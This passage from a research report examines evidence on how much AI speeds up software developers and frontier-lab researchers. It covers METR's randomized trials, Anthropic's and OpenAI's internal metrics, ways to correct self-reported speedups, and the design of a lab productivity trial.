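Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it might have saved. The four who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39% on the quiz. The time limit may also have made the benefit look smaller, since four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, while everyone with it finished.

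The result also depended on the study's design. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, but some of those without AI struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial, and the AI group was no longer clearly faster. The pilot was small, so its result may also have been partly due to chance.

In two earlier pilots, 25% to 35% of the people in the no-AI groups used AI anyway, which can hide some of the time AI saves. For example, if AI halves the time for a one-hour task and a quarter of the no-AI group uses it, that group averages 52.5 minutes instead of 60, and the measured saving drops from 50% to 43%.

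To avoid this problem, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave their comparison group a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code. The other group had an agent that could edit their code directly. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The 54 participants, all computer science students, were asked to build a small web game. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code less well. When everyone then had to extend the game without the agent, most of that advantage disappeared. A trial that ended when the code first worked would have recorded the time saved but missed this later effect.

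### Why the results differ

| Trial | AI tools | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Code suggestions, 2022 | A new toy program | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Code suggestions, 2022–2023 | Ordinary jobs at three companies | 26% more pull requests |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's coding features, 2024 | A set task in unfamiliar code | 21% less time, perhaps none |
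| METR's first trial | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | Own tasks in familiar projects | 19% more time |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o chat | Set tasks with a new library | No clear difference in time |
| METR's follow-up | Agents and other tools, late 2025 | Own tasks, with many withheld | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) |

Better tools can't explain the whole pattern, because the weakest tools produced the largest gain. Better tools are a more likely explanation for the change between METR's two trials, which had much the same design, though the returning developers had also had more time to learn to use AI.

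The kind of task probably matters more in the other comparisons. A toy server resembles many programs already online and is finished when it passes the tests. A change to a large project also has to fit the existing code and satisfy a reviewer. The freelancers and the Google engineers were working with code that was new to them, so AI could save them some searching and reading. METR's first group already knew their projects well and had less to gain. But the Trio programmers were learning something new and AI didn't clearly speed them up, so unfamiliar work doesn't guarantee that AI will save time. How people use the tool also matters.

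Counting output can give a different answer from timing a task. If developers work the same hours and complete 26% more pull requests, each one takes about 21% less time on average (1 ÷ 1.26 = 0.79). That happens to match Google's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. Developers could also complete more pull requests by working longer or splitting their work into smaller pieces. Timing a fixed task rules out both explanations, but it can't show whether people use the time they save to produce more.

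*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomized, and finds that their designs vary substantially. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research, although a single study typically uses about five. They concluded that AI can help programmers, but that the evidence doesn't support one answer for every setting. An average over such studies would be a poor estimate of AI's effect in any particular workplace.

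### Comparing two models instead

METR has considered several ways to fix its experiment. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and pay more, which might persuade reluctant developers to join. It could also assign some developers to use AI on every task and others to work without it. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason to refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. If METR gave everyone the same task, developers couldn't choose work to suit the trial, but the trial would then study work they hadn't chosen.

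METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot of the last approach, in which everyone could use AI. Participants randomly received either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

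This avoids the main reason for refusing to take part, and the task is closer to AI research than a toy server or a web game. But the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Fable 5 would have made people 1.8 times as fast as with no AI if Opus 4.6 didn't help at all, and 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 already doubled their speed. The trials with a no-AI group can't settle this, because none tested a model released after February 2026.

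The task probably also suits AI better than most research does. An agent can run the script after each change and see at once whether it got faster, while a researcher may wait weeks to learn whether an experiment was worth running. Reaching the same result in 4.4 hours also doesn't mean achieving 1.8 times as much in a day, because the easiest improvements to a script usually come first and the remaining 3.6 hours may add much less.

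## Whether trial results apply to work inside a frontier lab

METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed the developers down, even though they believed it had sped them up. AI might speed up engineers at a frontier lab, but they could still overestimate how much it helps. If AI doubled their speed and they reported that it had tripled, they would be overestimating their speed by a factor of 1.5, about as much as METR's developers did.

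### Why the slowdown probably doesn't carry over

The developers in METR's first trial used the models of early 2025. A year later, Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview, which should help more. The best trial evidence that newer models speed up work more is METR's follow-up, in which returning developers took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval included zero. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial could accept that AI had slowed them down at the time, but found a slowdown much harder to believe with the models available a few months later.

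Lab staff may also use more computing power on each task than the trial's participants did. Becker and colleagues note that people using Cursor normally get at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) from a model. Running many attempts in parallel and having another model pick the best might have made the AI more reliable, but the trial didn't test this.

Lab staff have more practice with AI too. In August 2025, 55% of the staff in Anthropic's survey used Claude for debugging every day, while fewer than half of the developers in METR's trial had used Cursor before. Practice should increase the speedup, though METR found no clear sign of this in the first 50 hours of Cursor use. Some of the measured gain could come from people getting worse at working without AI, and one Anthropic engineer was sure that their skills were fading.

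How much the codebase limits AI's usefulness depends on the job. The developers in METR's trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so nobody in its 2025 survey could have known its code that long, and AI should have been able to help them more. But some lab code is probably large and dependent on unwritten knowledge, as the projects in METR's trial were. AI should help more with a new script for one experiment than with the system that trains the company's main model.

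Quality standards also vary. METR's developers had to satisfy strict reviewers, while an Anthropic interviewee gave throwaway research code straight to Claude because the code's quality didn't matter much. Lower standards should increase the speedup, but only for code that people can safely throw away. A training program with a hidden error may run for days and produce a misleading result, so someone still has to check the program carefully.

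Lab staff can also change which tasks they do. METR thinks the tasks in its trials probably lay between those people would choose without AI and those they would choose with it. If so, the trials miss part of the gain from switching to work that suits AI. They also miss the tasks that participants withheld. One participant, who wrote about the study, didn't want to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI.

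METR's trial left out code review and design discussions, and lab researchers also spend time planning experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI has little effect on that work, its effect on their total working time is proportionally smaller than its effect on coding time, whether it slows coding down or speeds it up. For a researcher who codes half the time, a 19% slowdown in coding makes the same week's work take only 9.5% longer.

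Most of these differences favor AI, so the 2025 slowdown is poor evidence that AI slows down lab staff in 2026. But none shows that the gain is as large as fourfold. Paradis and colleagues warned that the effect of Google's internal tools in summer 2024 might not hold for other tools or at other times. Results from trials of public tools may likewise not hold for an unreleased model.

### Why the overestimate might

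Better tools shorten the time a task takes with AI, but METR's developers probably misjudged how long their tasks would have taken without it. Lab staff may find this time even harder to estimate. The Anthropic employee who hadn't written code for about five months had no recent experience to compare with.

Expertise in AI doesn't seem to prevent people from overestimating how much AI speeds up work. The machine-learning experts who tried to predict METR's result, some of them from frontier labs, were on average even less accurate than the developers. But the group also included academics, and the experts were judging other people's work.

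METR has since raised the same concern about Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees to help it judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR doubted that the respondents could accurately judge AI's effects on their work. METR was extrapolating from its own trials and had no new measurement of Anthropic's staff.

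The review also found reasons why the answers could be too low. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Lab staff may therefore underrate a model in one survey and overrate it in another, depending on which answer the question seems to encourage.

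Lab staff claim such a large gain that there is good reason to think AI does speed them up. When tasks vary a lot in difficulty, a developer can easily mistake a 20% loss of time for a 20% saving. It is much harder to imagine a fourfold gain by mistake, because that would mean finishing in about a day a job that used to take most of a week. But people can be sure that AI makes them faster without knowing whether it makes them twice or four times as fast.

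There is little evidence about how much people misjudge AI's effect on their own work. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that measured both the effect people believed AI had and its actual effect, using the same measure for the same people. The Copilot trial with freelancers comes close, and its participants underestimated their gain. METR also says that surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments do. But most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better tools could explain some of the difference.

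### Anthropic's reply to METR

In a December 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic acknowledged that METR's trial had found experienced developers overestimating AI's help on code they knew well. But it argued that the conditions METR linked to the slowdown, such as large, complex projects and unwritten knowledge, closely matched the types of tasks its staff said they didn't give to Claude. It said the gains its staff reported might therefore reflect "strategic AI delegation skills" that METR's study had not accounted for.

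Anthropic also found it significant that its staff's reasons for not using Claude resembled METR's explanations for the slowdown. It concluded that choosing suitable tasks is important for benefiting from AI, and that future studies should control carefully for task choice.

The argument reasonably explains why AI might help Anthropic's staff even though it slowed METR's developers. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts five of them to 30 minutes each but lengthens the other five to 75 minutes each. Using AI for everything takes 525 minutes instead of 600, a speedup of 1.14 times. Using it only for the first five takes 450 minutes, a speedup of 1.33 times.

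However, METR's developers could also choose whether to use AI on each task, and they were still slower on average. But they hadn't had months of practice at deciding when to use it, and they couldn't replace the tasks on their lists with others that suited AI better.

Some of Anthropic's interviews also fit the reply poorly. One person said they basically always let Claude make the first attempt at a coding problem, and another had begun using Claude Code for all their coding. A third compared Claude to Google Maps, which they once used only for unfamiliar routes but now followed even on their daily commute. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, so staff were presumably doing much less of the coding themselves. If their gains have grown since 2025, better models are a more likely reason than more careful selection.

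The larger problem is that people can choose tasks well without knowing how much time AI saves them, as long as they know which tasks it helps with most. The developers in METR's trial had some idea of which tasks those were, but badly misjudged how much time AI saved. The engineer who picks the right five tasks works 1.33 times as fast, but could sincerely report working twice as fast. Anthropic didn't time its staff's tasks with and without Claude, so its evidence that they choose well also comes from their own judgment. It acknowledged in the same study that the time savings they reported might reflect biased perceptions.

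### Correcting a reported fourfold speedup

A simple calculation illustrates how much this kind of error could matter for the March 2026 poll, but it isn't an estimate of Anthropic's true speedup.

For a task that takes 60 minutes by hand, METR's developers believed they had needed 48 minutes with AI when they had really needed 71. Someone who reports a fourfold speedup believes the task takes 15 minutes with AI. There are two simple ways to apply METR's error to that belief:

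- **The same ratio.** The true time was 1.19 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.5 times what developers believed. The 15 minutes become about 22, and the speedup is 2.7×.
- **The same share of the task.** The true time exceeded the believed time by 39% of the time the task takes by hand. The 15 minutes are 25% of that time, and 0.25 + 0.39 = 0.64, or about 38 minutes. The speedup is 1.6×.

The same corrections have very different effects on other reports from Anthropic's staff.

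| Reported speedup | Corrected by the same ratio | Corrected by the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (2025 study) | 1.0× | 0.95× |
| 4× (March 2026 poll) | 2.7× | 1.6× |
| 12× (with the best internal model, later in 2026) | 8.1× | 2.1× |

The ratio is right if people overestimate how long work would take without AI, and always by the same factor. This assumption fits METR's developers fairly well, because they recorded their time with AI accurately. The fixed share is right if people forget some extra work AI creates, such as checking its code, and that work depends on the size of the task rather than the speed of the AI.

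The fixed share caps the corrected speedup at 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6×, however large a speedup people report. That cap is hard to believe for a job that an agent finishes alone in a few minutes, but more plausible for code that a person has to read line by line.

No study shows which correction is right for the tools of 2026, or whether either is. Across the 95% interval for METR's slowdown, the ratio correction lowers the fourfold speedup to between 2.3× and 3.1×, and the fixed-share correction lowers it to between 1.2× and 2.1×. If lab staff instead resembled the Copilot freelancers, who guessed a gain of 1.35× when the real one was about 2.3×, the correction would raise the fourfold speedup to about 6.7×. The poll's question was about output, so all these figures assume that people would misjudge output as METR's developers misjudged time.

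### A trial that a lab could run

A lab could replace these guesses with a measurement. For example, 20 researchers could each work for two weeks with AI and two weeks without, in a random order. Before learning the order, each researcher would list the work they planned to do and write down what would count as finishing each part, so that nobody could later redefine success to favor the AI. Outsiders would score how valuable each part was.

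Participants would record elapsed hours and the hours that needed their attention. At the end of each week with AI, they would also estimate how much it had helped. The lab could then compare its staff's estimates with the measured effect and use the gap to interpret its larger polls.

Outside experts would grade the finished work without knowing whether the researcher had used AI. The lab would have to remove any labels showing that an agent wrote the code, although the style might still reveal it. The graders could check the work again some months later for unnoticed errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track the automation of AI research, recommends a similar check on how much AI-generated work is defective.

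The lab could choose what to randomize in several ways:

- **Weeks.** Each person works both with and without AI, which allows for differences in skill. But people may save the jobs that suit AI for the weeks when they can use it.
- **People.** Some use AI throughout and others never do. Nobody can move work between periods, but the lab needs more people, because some researchers are much more productive than others.
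- **Projects.** Whole teams work with or without AI. This includes delays in code review and other effects on colleagues, but a lab has few similar projects to compare.

A claimed fourfold speedup is easier to test than a small one. Suppose a researcher's weekly output typically differs from their own average by a factor of about 1.65, and AI helps everyone equally. If the true speedup were 2.7×, a trial with 20 people would usually give a result between about 2.2× and 3.4×, so it could distinguish 2.7× from both 1.6× and 4×.

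*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also suggests comparing people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on the same research tasks. Testing AI alone takes little extra work once the lab knows how people perform. It would help show how close AI is to doing research without people, which matters for timelines even if the present speedup is modest.

### Cost, refusal and secrecy

Participants in the 20-person trial would work without AI for a total of 40 person-weeks. If AI makes people four times as productive, the lab loses three quarters of the output they would have produced with AI, or 30 person-weeks of AI-assisted work. If the true gain is 1.5×, it loses about 13. The 130 people in Anthropic's March poll work about 1,700 person-weeks a quarter, so even the larger loss is under 2% of their quarterly output. The loss grows as AI improves, and METR expects such trials to become more expensive for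 this reason.

Finding people to run the trial may be harder than paying for it. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* describes a shortage of talent, especially people to run operations, as the main barrier to more trials. Its author also found that long, rigorous studies don't fit companies' release schedules, and recommends running them separately from releases, ideally every six months. A lab might replace a model before the trial's results were ready, but a measurement of how well staff judge their own speed could stay useful for longer.

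Staff may also refuse to take part. One developer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A lab can put more pressure on its employees than METR can on volunteers, but employees who resent having to work without AI may work slowly, which would make AI look more useful than it is. Being out of practice would have the same effect. Tools that colleagues had built with AI would have the opposite effect, because they would also help the people working without it.

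Because staff might refuse to work without AI, a lab could randomly choose who gets a new model first while the rest keep the old one. This trial would measure only the new model's advantage over the old one. To compare working with AI to working without it, the lab could also pay a small group of volunteers to work without AI.

A frontier lab could run a trial and still keep its research secret. According to the registry entry for *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a large technology company randomly gave some of its sales and support staff access to AI tools over several quarters in 2024 and 2025. Stanford researchers directed the analysis, but the company's own team carried it out and showed them only combined results. Under a similar arrangement, a lab could publish a speedup and its margin of error without revealing what anyone had worked on. Outsiders would still have to trust the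 lab's data, and they couldn't grade the work unless the lab let some of them see it under a confidentiality agreement.

The lab should also promise, before it knows the result, to publish it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could require redactions or veto publication. It did neither, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. A veto would be a particular problem for a trial, because companies might publish only the results they liked. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that a lab might find several outcomes awkward. If people with AI did far better than AI alone, that could undermine the marketing of AI agents, and the public could be alarmed if AI alone did best.

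No frontier lab seems to have published a trial like this of its own researchers. The Google trial came close in some ways, but its engineers worked on a set task rather than AI research. METR's *Featured Research* lists many reviews and model evaluations that METR carried out with AI companies up to September 2026, but no randomized productivity trial inside any of those companies. METR's later assessment of Anthropic included interviews, which can uncover delays that a trial would miss. However, interviewees still have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

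## What companies' work records show

A lab can learn something about its researchers' speed without asking anyone to stop using AI, because merged pull requests, agent sessions and requests for help all leave records. These records also cover staff who ignore surveys and routine work that people wouldn't think to mention.

Companies' work records can't show how much a team would have done without AI. If a team merges 100 pull requests one spring and 200 the next, some of the increase may come from having more chips and another year of experience.

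### Anthropic's counts of its own code

Anthropic has published three figures about its code, and each measures something different.

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 67% more | Merged pull requests per engineer per day, after engineers adopted Claude Code | 2025 |
| Over 80% | Share of the lines merged to production (the code that runs real systems) that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | May 2026 |
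| 8× | Lines merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 |

Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. That share can rise without engineers producing more code. If an engineer used to type 100 lines a day and now types 20 while Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but the total is still 100 lines.

Anthropic gives two baselines for the eightfold increase in the same essay, 2024 alone and the whole period from 2021 to 2025. They can't both be exact, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. For example, if output per engineer in 2025 averaged twice the 2024 level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The comparison with 2024 is safer to use because Anthropic defines it more precisely.

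Together, the share and the increase suggest that Claude writes well over 80% of the code. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all typed by hand, would now merge 800. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of those, 160 would come from elsewhere, and the engineer would be typing more than before Claude Code existed, which is hard to believe at a company where some staff no longer write code. More likely, Anthropic's conservative counting method leaves out some of Claude's lines and classifies automatically generated code as not Claude's.

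Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. That removes one reason to pad the code, but an agent can write long code even if nobody wants it to. The median gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in the March 2026 poll was also lower, at about fourfold.

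### From lines of code to finished software

Other developers have seen a similar jump in lines of code but a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined the developers' public activity with data on when each person adopted an AI tool, then compared each adopter with someone who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier. They didn't use non-adopters from the same year because many people who don't appear to use AI use it privately.

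| Measure | Interactive agents alone | All AI tools together |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4× | 17.3× |
| Pull requests | 1.65× | 2.5× |
| Releases (packaged versions for people to use) | 1.2× | 1.3× |

Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, work alongside the developer. The last column adds code autocomplete and agents that work alone on a task. With all of these, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of related changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases.

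Anthropic's engineers merged 67% more pull requests after adopting Claude Code, compared with 65% more for these developers, and the growth in lines of code was also nearly the same. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Anthropic's two figures come from different years and its staff do different work. Still, developers can write eight times as much code and finish only a fifth more software.

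Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing a change or preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If code (C) and human effort (H) start out equally important, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

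output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and ten times the code raises it by 26%. An unlimited supply would add almost nothing more. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the result would be similar for any process in which people have to handle what AI produces.

The developers chose when to adopt AI, and people may try a new tool just as they start a busy project. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched people on their previous 12 weeks of activity. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They also counted large and small releases equally, so they could have missed software improving more with each release.

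The study found little sign of a hidden benefit in four large app marketplaces. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. Either the extra apps are poor or users need longer to find them. The 30% can't be used to estimate a frontier lab's gain, because a lab doesn't depend on an app store and the study leaves out software that companies build for themselves.

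### A company that set out to double its pull requests

A company's internal records can cover the same people for longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

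The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 a month by April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

Only part of this increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own output before adopting AI, then adjusted for the change in output among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 40, while those coworkers go from 20 to 27. The developer's output has doubled, but the estimated effect of AI is only 40 ÷ 27, or about 1.5×. The study's main estimate is 1.46×.

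Even that figure is uncertain, because the company didn't decide at random who would use AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18% after adoption, and neither was statistically clear. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. By their month-by-month estimates, developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after adoption and twice as many after nine. Both METR's first trial and Anthropic's March poll could have missed gains that take this long to appear.

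There is little sign that developers inflated their pull request counts, for example by splitting one change into two, though a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues stress that these checks are evidence against gaming but don't measure how valuable the extra code was.

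Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the true effect could be zero. This fits METR's suspicion that large, old projects contributed to the slowdown in its first trial. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the code. The company didn't have to undo changes more often, so there is no clear sign that quality fell, but some defects take more than a few months to appear.

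Anthropic also has a Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. This helps overworked reviewers, but they would still have needed another way to find the other two thirds.

### Choosing the next step

Code counts leave out the decisions that make up much of a researcher's day. To study those decisions, Anthropic used records of Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model did badly on a test. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or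 the researcher had the better idea.

The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion at 51% of these moments and Mythos Preview's at 64%. With only 129 moments, chance could easily move the 64% figure by eight points in either direction.

Anthropic acknowledges that the test wasn't a fair contest, because the researchers had already gone wrong at each of these moments. When it ran the same test at 127 moments where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

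How good the models' judgment looks therefore depends on how often researchers take detours. If one decision in ten is a detour and the rest are strong, a model that has the better idea at 64% of detours and 20% of strong decisions would have the better idea 24% of the time overall (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). It would match the researcher overall only if about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. Real sessions also contain many middling decisions, which neither rate covers.

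A model that does worse on average could still be useful as a second opinion. But it is hard for researchers to know when to follow its advice, because they usually think their plan is good even when it will waste their time. Anthropic could identify the detours only in hindsight.

Using Claude as the judge let Anthropic compare nine models at more than a hundred moments each, which would have taken people a long time. But Claude might favor suggestions that resemble its own. Anthropic ran the test on strong moments partly to check for this, and the low score shows that Claude doesn't automatically favor a model's suggestions. It could still have a smaller bias that affects only close cases.

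The judge also had to guess where the models' suggestions would have led, because nobody tried them. A sensible-sounding experiment might have crashed or taken a week. The rise from 51% to 64% is somewhat better evidence than either figure alone, since a constant bias would affect both models equally. Anthropic could run a stronger test by asking researchers to grade some of the same pairs without knowing which suggestion came from Claude, and then trying a few of the suggestions.

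### Rating Anthropic's research from 0 to 5

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which divides a frontier lab's work into more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating.

| Level | What AI does |
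|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then, for example with looking things up, but doesn't change how people work |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and checks everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
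| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Of the work Anthropic measured, Claude led 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that level would require an AI system to find a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use without a person.

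According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based the ratings on about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, which it sorted into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level.

This method covers far more work than a survey of 130 people could, but the records may be biased toward AI. An agent logs every command it runs, while a researcher may have the decisive idea away from the computer and mention it to only one colleague, so a judge who reads the records could easily give Claude too much credit. The July sample also includes Cadillac tasks and leaves out any work that people had dropped. Epoch AI called its own ratings "quite subjective", even though people made them.

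The rise since February may also look more sudden than it was, because the scale has only six levels. If a quarter of the tasks moved from 3.4 to 3.6 on a finer scale and the judge rounded each score, the share at level 4 would jump from zero to 25%, though staff might hardly notice the change. The index would show the same jump if those tasks had moved from 3.0 to 4.0.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the levels describe how people and AI divide a task, not how long it takes, so the same index could correspond to very different speedups. To calculate a speedup, suppose the shares are percentages of the hours the work would take by hand, with 26% at level 4, 64% at level 3 and the remaining 10% no faster than before.

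| Human time on work that AI leads | Human time on collaborative work | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 19% longer, as in METR's first trial | 1.01× |
| Half as long | Unchanged | 1.15× |
| A tenth as long | Unchanged | 1.31× |
| A tenth as long | Half as long | 2.24× |

Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from collaborative work, which gets much less attention than the 26% of work that Claude leads. Even if that 26% took no human time, researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast unless AI also sped up the rest. The index is more useful for judging how close AI is to doing research without people, and for that question the lack of any work at level 5 matters as much as the rise at level 4.

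### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI had published its own records eleven days earlier in *Research acceleration* (2026), which says the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. OpenAI made that judgment itself, using its own definition of an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

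Much of the evidence from OpenAI is about how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Heavy use of AI is a poor guide to output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. OpenAI's researchers have even less reason to economize because their employer makes the models.

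OpenAI also added up the hours its agents ran. For every eight-hour day of human work, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. But an agent that watches a training run for eight hours hasn't necessarily replaced eight hours of human work, since a person might have looked at the run twice. An agent can also do in ten minutes what would take a person all morning. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Raj says in *AI is now building AI* that roughly 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August, and the same caution applies to that figure.

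The number of experiments per active experimenter measures research more directly. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The company points out that its computing power had also grown a lot, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

The fall in OpenAI researchers' requests for help from colleagues is a smaller piece of evidence, but a more persuasive one, because nobody would think to exaggerate it. Researchers were posting fewer technical questions in one of the company's main internal help channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked them up. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers seem to be getting help from agents instead of waiting for a colleague, which could save time that wouldn't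 show up in a count of code.

Agents did little of the planning. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's categories and found more of every kind of work in August than in January, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. Plans are short, so their share of the text probably understates their importance, but OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

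To measure how often the agents succeeded, OpenAI had an AI classifier read their sessions and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, though the figures leave out sessions whose outcome was unclear. Over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Tasks that would take a person a few days, like those in OpenAI's definition of an intern, probably need more help, because OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

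This is consistent with the claim to have built an intern, since the definition allows for human direction, but it leaves the time saved very uncertain. On a six-hour task, a researcher who types one sentence to an agent saves nearly all of the time, while one who spends three hours repairing the agent's work saves at most half. Both have stepped in at least once.

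## From faster coding to faster AI progress

If AI speeds up only the coding, a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law gives the effect on a researcher's whole job. The overall speedup is

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the part took and s is how many times faster it has become. Suppose a researcher spent 40% of her time coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The same work now takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of the time, so she is 1.43 times as fast overall. Even if the coding took no time at all, she could never be more than 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6).

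By this rule, faster coding alone can make someone four times as fast only if coding used to take up more than three quarters of their time. Otherwise, AI must also be speeding up other parts of the job, or people must have changed what they do.

### What people do with cheap code

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out any gain from changing the list. Before she had AI, the researcher might have spent an afternoon deciding which of five ideas was worth coding. Now an agent can code all five while she does something else, and she can look at the results, which saves her some of that thinking.

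Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft by a researcher at METR, treats this as a standard problem in economics, in which people change what they buy when one price falls. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. With an elasticity of ε, and assuming that people divide their time sensibly, output in the same number of hours rises by a factor of

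((1 − p) + p × s^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

As ε approaches 1, this becomes s^p. For the researcher who coded 40% of the time and now codes four times as fast, the results are:

| Elasticity | Overall gain |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions, Amdahl's law) | 1.43× |
| 0.5 | 1.56× |
| 1 | 1.74× |
| 2 | 2.2× |
| Unlimited (coding can replace everything else) | 4× |

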